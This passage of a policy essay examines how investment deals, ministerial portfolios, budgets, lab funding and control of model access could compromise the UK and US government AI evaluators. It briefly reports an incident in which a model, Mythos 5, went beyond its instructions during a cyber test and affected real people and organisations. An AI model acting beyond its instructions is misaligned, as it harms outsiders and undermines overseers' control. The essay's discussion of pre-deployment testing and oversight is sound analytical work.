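The pressure on a government to keep a lab happy is probably greatest between the announcement of an investment and the start of construction, even though the government has received little by then. The company can still leave at that stage, losing very little. Once it has built a data centre, it can't easily move it, so the government has less reason to worry about offending it. Britain has been in the earlier position with OpenAI for over a year.

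OpenAI also publicly named regulation as a condition of its investment, so at least one lab has already connected the two. None of the accounts of the pause suggests that OpenAI asked for anything about AISI's tests, and a lab with complaints about copyright and electricity prices has more important things to bargain for than a better test report.

### American contracts, land and power

Most of the labs are already in the United States, so its government doesn't need to persuade them to come. Instead, it buys from them, rents property to them and promotes their exports.

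In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, worth up to $200 million each, though the department could spend much less. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, then announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply their chatbots for $1 per agency and Google for 47 cents. The labs evidently set these prices to gain a foothold in government, and agencies would find it harder to switch from products that their staff used every day.

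In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four federal sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, to offer for data centres and new power plants. The president signed an order that month to speed up permits. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to join the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research.

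The original Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners launched at the White House in January 2025, was to invest $500 billion over four years. The money was private, but President Trump announced the project and promised help with electricity. By that September, when OpenAI announced the British version, it was already using the first data centre, in Abilene, Texas, though that site is a small part of the planned $500 billion.

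In August 2025 the US government also became a shareholder in the industry, taking roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Intel makes no frontier models, so the stake doesn't give the government a direct financial interest in a test result. But the government does gain if demand for AI chips stays high, so it has a diffuse reason to want good news about AI.

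A trade agreement between the United States and Britain includes their AI evaluators. The two governments signed it in September 2025, and DSIT later credited it with billions in investment. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government lists joint aims for AI. These include promoting exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" and advancing the partnership between the two institutes, including staff exchanges, towards "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". Much of the institutes' joint work is ordinary science, such as developing better ways to measure what models can do. But their stated mission is to promote secure innovation, and evaluators sometimes have to report that an innovation is insecure.

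### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

So far the worry has been that a commercial tie makes a government too friendly. In early 2026 one made the American government hostile.

The military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

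Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. A second version of the label rested on a different law, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while considering the case.

The Pentagon objected that Anthropic had put too many limits on its model; the dispute was not about test results. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, runs the American evaluator, but both departments answer to the same president. An official who wanted to please the White House that spring would have had a reason to welcome bad news about Claude, and perhaps good news about its competitors.

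This affects how much readers can learn from a critical report. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, testers caught 180 of the 200 flawed ones and raised no false alarms, so every reported flaw was real. Suppose that hostile officials get the institute to report a flaw in one in ten of the 800 sound models. That adds 80 false reports to the 180 true ones, and the chance that a reported flaw is real falls from 100% to 180 in 260, or 69%. An institute therefore can't build trust by publishing critical reports if readers suspect that the criticism is political.

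Findings are hard to fabricate because a lab can ask to see the transcript. Officials could more easily choose to examine one lab more thoroughly than the others. Every flaw they reported would be real, but the comparison between labs would be misleading.

The quarrel also gives the British government a new reason to care how a particular company's model does in AISI's tests. The government may see a lab that has fallen out with Washington as a good prospect for investment in Britain, and a lab that Washington favours may come with American diplomatic support.

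### Australia and Japan

Like Britain, Australia has combined these subjects. On 1 April, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic, tied to a national plan for capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Anthropic said it would share findings about its models with Australia's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint evaluations, and that it was exploring investment in Australian data centres.

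The Australian Government settled its relationship with a lab before it had a working evaluator. Nearly two months later, the institute was still "currently being established", according to the government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes a separate agreement with Britain. A new institute can benefit from having a willing lab from the start, but it will also inherit a partnership whose terms it had little chance to shape.

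Japan dealt with testing in its own agreement. In October 2025, as Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, the company signed a memorandum of cooperation on evaluating AI with the Japan AI Safety Institute itself. An agreement of this kind gives testers their own relationship with the lab. If a data-centre plan collapsed, the testing agreement would still stand, whereas in Britain it would be one section of a document whose other sections had failed. A separate agreement doesn't guarantee separate conversations, however, as Amodei also met the prime minister on the Tokyo trip.

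The table sets the main agreements beside what had come of them.

| Country | Lab | Date | What was promised | What was delivered | Evaluator named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Anthropic | February 2025 | Explore AI for online public services; continue research with AISI | Anthropic chosen to help build and pilot a GOV.UK assistant | Yes |
| UK | OpenAI | July 2025 | Explore public-service uses and data centres; possibly share more information with AISI | Led to the Stargate UK announcement | Yes |
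| UK | OpenAI, with Nvidia and Nscale | September 2025 | Explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026; no construction at Cobalt Park by July | No |
| UK | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Explore Gemini for Government; priority access for scientists and AISI | Separate research agreement with AISI | Yes |
| US | Anthropic | July 2025 | Defense Department work worth up to $200 million | Military use, until the president ordered agencies to stop in February 2026 | Not in the announcement |
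| Japan | Anthropic | October 2025 | Cooperation on evaluating AI | The signed agreement | Yes, as a signatory |
| Australia | Anthropic | April 2026 | Support for the national AI plan; shared findings and joint evaluations | The signed agreement; the evaluator was still being set up in May 2026 | Yes |

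## Where the evaluators sit in government and who funds them

DSIT, the ministry that signed the three British memoranda, ran AISI as a directorate with no legal existence of its own. People at more than one level above the testers therefore also wanted the investment.

### Inside the technology department

The technology secretary's junior minister for AI had the same mixture of duties. In 2024–25 this was Feryal Clark, whose brief included AISI, AI regulation and "AI opportunities", according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*. The next AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had AISI, AI opportunities and Tech for Growth in his brief, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*.

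The civil service also put AI promotion and testing under one person. Oliver Ilott became DSIT's most senior AI official in August 2025, and his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists two responsibilities, AI opportunities and AISI. Ilott was a founding director of AISI, so he probably already thought testing mattered.

When two departments disagree, their ministers write to each other and someone more senior has to settle the argument. At DSIT, however, one official could weigh an awkward test result against an investment without anyone outside the department knowing. This weakness of the post is not evidence that Ilott ever did so.

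### Where AISI has sat since July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. Official pages still give different locations for AISI. The UK government fact sheet on the changes put it in the Cabinet Office. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed it more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, leads that office (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). At the end of November, the footer of AISI's own website still placed it in DSIT.

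The website is almost certainly out of date. The Cabinet Office has since issued the announcements about AISI's leaders, and Narayan's official profile lists the institute among his Cabinet Office duties.

The move formally separated testing from investment. AI Growth Zones, data infrastructure and the Sovereign AI fund went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), while AISI went to the Cabinet Office. But Narayan is a minister in both departments, and *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists both AISI and the growth zones among his responsibilities. His post therefore resembles that of the minister in the hypothetical data-centre case.

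*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) called it unclear how much of this scattered AI policy Narayan would oversee from day to day. A consultant it quoted expected the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to be the one seeking inward investment. If Reynolds negotiates the deals and Narayan mostly handles safety, the conflict moves up to Burnham. It would be milder there, because a prime minister has many other concerns, but Narayan would still have growth zones to fill.

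The officials who run the growth zones are probably better separated from the testers than they were, because the two groups now work in different departments. Anyone who wanted a softer report would have to ask a colleague in another department, who could refuse. However, the government has also put a new AI Taskforce in the same office as AISI, with a remit to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity across the country". Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and Romeo. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

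Other parts of the reorganisation suggest that it was not meant to keep security and investment apart. The Investment Security Unit, which checks foreign takeovers for national security risks, moved the other way, from the Cabinet Office to BIST. Cyber policy went to the culture department, separating it from AI security work for the first time, according to The Record. That is awkward for the institute, which spends much of its time testing whether models can break into computer networks.

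Some individuals have also worked on both testing and investment. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had a second job as the prime minister's AI adviser, in which she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). When she gave up both full-time posts in September 2026, Narayan credited her with "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

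AISI's current director, Henry de Zoete, came to the post from a part-time job attracting investment to Britain. DSIT hired him for that job in March (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026), and AISI announced his new position in August (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

### What AISI's directors can decide without ministers

AISI's original mandate was mostly about knowledge. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary at the time, wrote to a House of Lords committee that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would test new types of AI and make its work available to the world.

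Donelan also expected the institute to bring an economic benefit, since making advanced AI safer would "pave the way for increased adoption" of it in Britain. Peter Kyle made a similar connection when he renamed AISI in February 2025. He opened his statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) with the plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies, then said that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks.

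A reasonable argument for this is that people won't use products they distrust, so an institute that finds dangers and gets them fixed helps the industry in the long run, provided its findings are true. A minister who fully believed this would never soften a report, but might still want to delay bad news until after an investment announcement, because the announcement has a set date and trust takes years to build.

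In principle, a minister could tell AISI which model to test first or when to publish, and the director would have no legal ground for refusing. AISI has no statute of its own, so no law reserves any decision for its directors. As British civil servants, they act for ministers, who answer to Parliament for what civil servants do.

The directors do have to follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice, or to knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. The code is valuable protection against false reports, but it does little to stop officials from withholding results from the public, because an official who briefs the minister accurately in private has complied even if the public never sees the result. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the agency can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

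DSIT once planned to change this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that an AI bill would turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run day to day. In November 2026, the Commons committee that covers business and technology found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

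### The committee that could not get a meeting

Parliamentary scrutiny matters more for an institute like this one, which has no statute of its own, because MPs are among the few outsiders who can question it and expect an answer. MPs had to wait for an answer in the summer of 2026.

In July the Business and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, asked to meet AISI. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete to complain that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a reply within eight days and copied the letter to Narayan.

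The letter could be a sign of an institute avoiding scrutiny, but there is a duller explanation. The committee's request arrived in the month when the government abolished AISI's department, and the institute changed directors in August. A consultant who worked with the government told Ball at the time that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. AISI did appear before the committee on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of four AI companies, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records. (The committee had changed its name along with the department.)

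The episode seems to have done no lasting damage. Five weeks later, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the same MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This is the right division of labour, but it works only if MPs can find out what the testers told the government.

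### What AISI gains by being inside

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, and No. 10 published it that afternoon.

*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

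Few outside organisations could get a technical warning into a prime minister's testimony within a day. The case is good evidence of AISI's influence but weaker evidence of its independence, because the quoted warnings concern the whole industry and so threaten no particular company's contract. Burnham also wants an international agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, and the letter helped him argue for one. A letter about a serious flaw in one lab's model, sent in the week that lab was due to announce a data centre, would be a harder test of independence.

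Access to secret information is a second advantage. Donelan argued that only governments can test for some dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge and could expose a private company to legal trouble. A tester has to know how to make a weapon to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for it would work. An evaluator outside government could get security clearances for its staff, but the agencies that hold the secrets would still decide what to share. AISI's previous director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and went back there in August.

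AISI also seems to have done good work while DSIT was in charge. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting top technical staff on lower pay than the private sector offers. An institute that existed only to please investors would not have found so many vulnerabilities. But we can't tell from that number whether some other finding reached a minister's office and was not passed on.

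AISI's reputation has become an economic asset. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) argues that AISI's early access to models helps both national security and growth, and describes a British AI assurance industry (businesses that check AI systems and vouch for them) of more than 12,500 people that has grown up around it. This gives even a growth-minded minister an economic reason not to interfere with its tests, since nobody will buy assurance from a country known for doctoring its results. But the same minister would want to keep the labs happy, because AISI's access depends on their goodwill, and these two motives conflict when a test goes badly.

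Stigler's theory fitted AISI poorly because the institute had so little that an industry would want, but it may soon have more to offer the labs. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. A lab would benefit from a standard that matched what it already did and that its competitors would have to spend money to meet. Lobbying AISI would therefore become more worthwhile, even if the standard were voluntary.

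### The American evaluator and the White House

The American evaluator began inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Under President Biden, the leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and follow its guidelines. When it was first renamed, in June 2025, it lost the word "safety" from its name and gained its dual mandate, including the duty to resist foreign regulation. Lutnick said the renamed centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", an unusual combination of tasks for an examiner. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, put "Advancing Innovation" at the front of the name and did not restore "safety".

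By then the centre's leadership was unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also served as acting director since.

Around the time of the firing, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October The Information, a news website, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the planned move, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

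The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

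The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it cited the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology.

The two reports differ in detail, but together they make it likely that the White House has taken a more direct role. Neither gives an example of someone changing a finding. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress was asking why by August, after Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross but before the reported plan to move staff, so the timing fits several explanations.

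The argument for coordination is serious, because the White House is making decisions about frontier models and it makes sense for the people deciding to hear from the people testing. The British government moved AISI towards the prime minister for much the same reason, but it did so in a published document, so MPs know which minister to hold accountable. Under an informal arrangement, the commerce secretary remains formally responsible while someone else may be giving the instructions, and Congress could have trouble finding out who made a decision.

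After the quarrel with Anthropic, staff who report to the White House could also face pressure to be lenient with one lab and harsh with another.

### Budgets

Britain has spent far more on testing. The taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) started in 2023 with £100 million. AISI reports that by mid-2026 it was getting £66 million per financial year, along with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

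In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60%. Over six years, the increase would be about 30%.

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with a lab is worth up to 20 years of the centre's funding.

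A government that controls an evaluator's budget can influence its reports without editing them, by paying for fewer or shallower tests. A report that finds no problems can then be as unreliable as one whose findings were suppressed. Underfunding could have this effect even if no one intends it.

AISI's growing budget suggests that it has not lost the government's support over its findings. The Treasury justified the October package partly by saying that it "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here", and the same package put another £60 million into the Sovereign AI fund. AISI may therefore get more money because ministers think it is good for investment. This helps AISI while they are right, but a series of damaging reports would show how much the Treasury values its work apart from any benefit to investment.

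OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give their country's evaluator more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a better-equipped examiner of their own products. OpenAI may want better testing, or it may prefer to deal with one federal tester that cannot block a release rather than several state regulators that could fine it. A bigger budget would help the testers in either case.

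### Money and credits from the labs

AISI doesn't charge for tests, but labs have contributed to research it organises. The main example is the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers studying how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing credits. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, which helped bring the total to £27 million.

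AISI runs the grant competition, and OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects are chosen. The sum is about a fifth of the fund and less than a tenth of AISI's annual government funding, and it goes to outside researchers rather than the testers' salaries. It seems unlikely that anyone would suppress a test result for this money. A subtler risk is that AISI will want these donors to give again, and the officials who manage the fund work in the same small organisation as the people who test the donors' models.

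OpenAI and Anthropic will make a larger contribution to a different body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The October package included £100 million for the lab, and the two companies will support it with up to £200 million in model credits, which let the holder use a company's models without paying. Their contribution could be twice the government's and about three times AISI's annual budget. The credits will probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because credits are normally valued at the price customers pay and not at the cost of running the model.

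The Treasury listed the Biosecurity Lab separately from AISI, so these credits do not fund the people who test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies. If AISI wanted to announce that a new version of Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, and the country's new biosecurity laboratory relied on free use of Claude, the government would have to consider that reliance as well as the investment it hoped for. Narayan, who is responsible for AISI, has also promoted the laboratory as "a major new global institution".

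### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

The AI Security Institute's agreement with Google DeepMind is a research partnership and involves no payment for testing. The two signed a research memorandum of understanding in December 2025, which the institute presented as an expansion of their existing collaboration. Google DeepMind shares proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two teams do research and publish together.

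They chose three subjects. The first is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which might reveal a plan to cause harm. The second is how a model can damage people's wellbeing even while following their instructions. The third is AI's effect on the economy, which they planned to study by simulating real work tasks.

AISI could learn things from this access that it would never discover by prompting a finished product. The access could be very valuable on Mehta's scale for the depth of testing. Both sides would also benefit from true answers on these subjects.

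Working with a lab for a long time may make researchers reluctant to criticise it. Laffont and Tirole included friendship among the ways a firm can reward an agency, and a researcher who has spent a year writing a paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind may find it unpleasant to tell the world that the company's new model is dangerous. AISI could reduce this problem by having different staff do the joint research and the testing, though with a little over 100 technical experts it might struggle to find enough people who know the models well. If Google DeepMind ended the arrangement, the researchers who had built their work around its models would also lose access to them.

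## Access to models and who can withhold it

Any lab, not just Google DeepMind, can withdraw its voluntary access, which could leave AISI's researchers with nothing to study. Only legislation could give AISI the power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Ministers have shelved a planned law on compulsory testing. A lab might withdraw access to punish AISI for a harsh report. AISI did lose access to new models in September 2026, but the objection to its access seems to have come mainly from the White House.

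### How a pre-deployment test works

Government testing of a model before its release begins with an agreement, which the lab can refuse or negotiate. In May 2026 the American evaluator, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

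The lab then supplies a model, and the version testers need depends on what they are testing. To find out what a model can do, they need it without safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses to answer questions about anthrax may still be able to answer them. NIST reports that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. AISI ran a cyber test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But to find out whether the safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will get.

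Testers also need access at the right time. Testing an early version leaves the lab time to fix flaws, but further training can change the model, so the results may not hold for the version people end up using. Testing a nearly finished version avoids this problem, but fixing a flaw might then delay the launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at various stages of development, which provides some of the benefits of both early and late testing. The lab still chooses the versions, and testers may have no way to check that the model it releases is the one they examined.

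The lab also sets the launch date, which determines how long the testers have. The American cyber programme allows the government up to 30 days but sets no minimum. Suppose an institute has six people testing a model for eight hours a day. They can do 960 hours of testing in 20 working days, but only 240 if the lab hands over the model a week before launch. If the lab also limits them to sending prompts, Mehta's placeholder weights reduce the 240 hours to the equivalent of 48 with full access, a twentieth of the 960. In all three cases, the lab could truthfully announce that a government institute had tested its model.

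Testers also depend on the lab for information about a model's training and safeguards. In September 2025 AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their joint work on safeguards. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave its testers non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked. A tester who knows how a filter works can quickly target weak points that an outside attacker might need months to find. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the new American programme to face more probing questions about their training data and their own attempts to break their models. Companies can decline to answer these questions, and testers can't ask about documents they don't know exist.

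After the test, the institute tells the lab about the flaws it found, and the lab decides which to fix. Labs probably take part mainly because this gives them free help from people with expertise that few companies have. Anthropic singled out governments' knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence. A lab therefore has good reason to want a blunt report, as long as it is private. Any pressure on the testers to be gentle should mostly affect what they tell ministers and the public.

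In Britain, the lab alone decides whether to release a model. The same is formally true in the United States, where the June 2026 order on frontier models rules out any mandatory licence, but the government had a good deal of influence over releases that summer.

### American influence over who gets new models

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, set up the voluntary cyber tests and invited developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners would get early access and could strengthen their defences before attackers had the same tools.

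Within two weeks the government had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, an intervention the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". The Congressional Research Service describes it more broadly, as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials used export control law after Anthropic had released the model, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards. They had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Transformer found it hard to tell whether they were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company the administration disliked. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether export rules could support the ban.

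OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding who could join the early-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously run themselves. The White House still called participation voluntary, as Constantin noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

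The June order also told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework by 1 August. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what they had written, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with selected companies, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework:

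- covers only closed models, which developers do not publish for others to run and modify, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly;
- restricts which government employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who opens it;
- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge.

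According to Fortune (2026), officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, instead of early versions that leave more time to fix problems.

Even people briefed on the framework could not tell whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners. The British government did not answer Axios's questions about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AISI's access to American models might therefore depend on a document that nobody in Britain has read.

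CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The campaign group Protect Democracy had requested the government's records and sued for them, and it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". A month later Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), wrote that the government had still not released the framework and that it was still unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with other governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

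Think tanks that usually disagree both say the system is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and the more left-wing Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes much the same argument. They are probably right about that summer. After the government cut off access to Fable 5, a lab would have found it hard to treat the next request as optional. Because the criteria were unpublished, it would also have found it hard to challenge a decision.

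The secrecy may also favour the largest labs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and Fortune described smaller labs' fear that the framework would entrench "government-approved" models. Such a framework would fit Stigler's theory much better than anything AISI could offer a lab, because it would give large companies an official approval that their rivals could not get. But the reports do not show that the large labs asked for it, and according to Axios the framework explicitly does not cover released open models.

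### How AISI lost access to new models

AISI's access still looked secure five months after Anthropic gave it the unreleased Mythos model. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) covered the story on 9 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. In its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set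 of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to expand access at home and abroad. The announcement did not identify who had decided on the restriction.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

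An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

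On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters summarised the story the next day but had no immediate response from President Trump's representatives or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public evidence for the reversal was therefore weaker than the evidence for the request, which officials in both countries had described anonymously to reporters. By November Cavanaugh and Camilleri were writing that access had returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks before Politico's story, and the Reuters summary did not mention whether it would now get that model.

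Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied with the White House's request, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. A suspicious reader might instead conclude that Anthropic was punishing AISI for a report it had published on 4 August, about a test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions and affected real people and organisations.

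This seems unlikely. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in general, so it did not single out AISI. In October Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident on the same day as a further report from AISI, which suggests they were still on reasonable terms. The incident may have worried American officials, because AISI had deliberately left the test connected to the internet, but the official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason.

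### Does relying on goodwill make testers cautious?

AISI wants to test each lab's next model, and the lab can refuse. AISI's testers might therefore be lenient with the current one. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the lab is to retaliate and on what AISI cares about.

Suppose a lab offers AISI four models a year, and a damaging report makes the lab 10 percentage points more likely to withhold them all for a year. By publishing the report, AISI then loses 0.4 tests on average. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, testers found a serious flaw in 18% of their tests, so 0.4 tests would find about 0.07 flaws. An institute that cared only about safety should publish if warning the public about one flaw does more than 7% as much good as finding another. Even if the lab withheld its models for five years, the threshold would rise only to 36%.

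Officials might weigh things differently, because people notice when a model is missing. The absence of Mythos 5.1 led to newspaper stories and a question to the prime minister in the Commons, whereas a softened sentence in a report would probably have led to neither. Caution is also more tempting when the lab has already fixed the flaw, because publishing it then does less good. Readers still need to know how often the lab's models have such flaws.

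The 2026 episode is some evidence against the simplest version of this argument. In August, AISI published an embarrassing report about Anthropic's model, even though it needed Anthropic's goodwill as much as ever. But the case was unusual because the model had affected outsiders, and AISI would have struggled to keep that quiet. We can therefore infer little from the report about how AISI words a finding that only it and the lab know about.

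If the White House was behind the loss of Mythos 5.1, a milder report in August would not have saved AISI's access. In that case, AISI has less reason to avoid offending labs, since they may withhold models whatever it finds, but a new reason to avoid offending the American government. If American testers found nothing alarming in a model and AISI then found a way to make it attack a power grid, publishing this would embarrass an administration that had cut off AISI's access for weeks and could do so again. British officials might hesitate to publish even if the lab had no objection.

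A British law against lobbying by AI companies would do nothing about this kind of pressure, which would come from another government.

### Do investment deals secure access?

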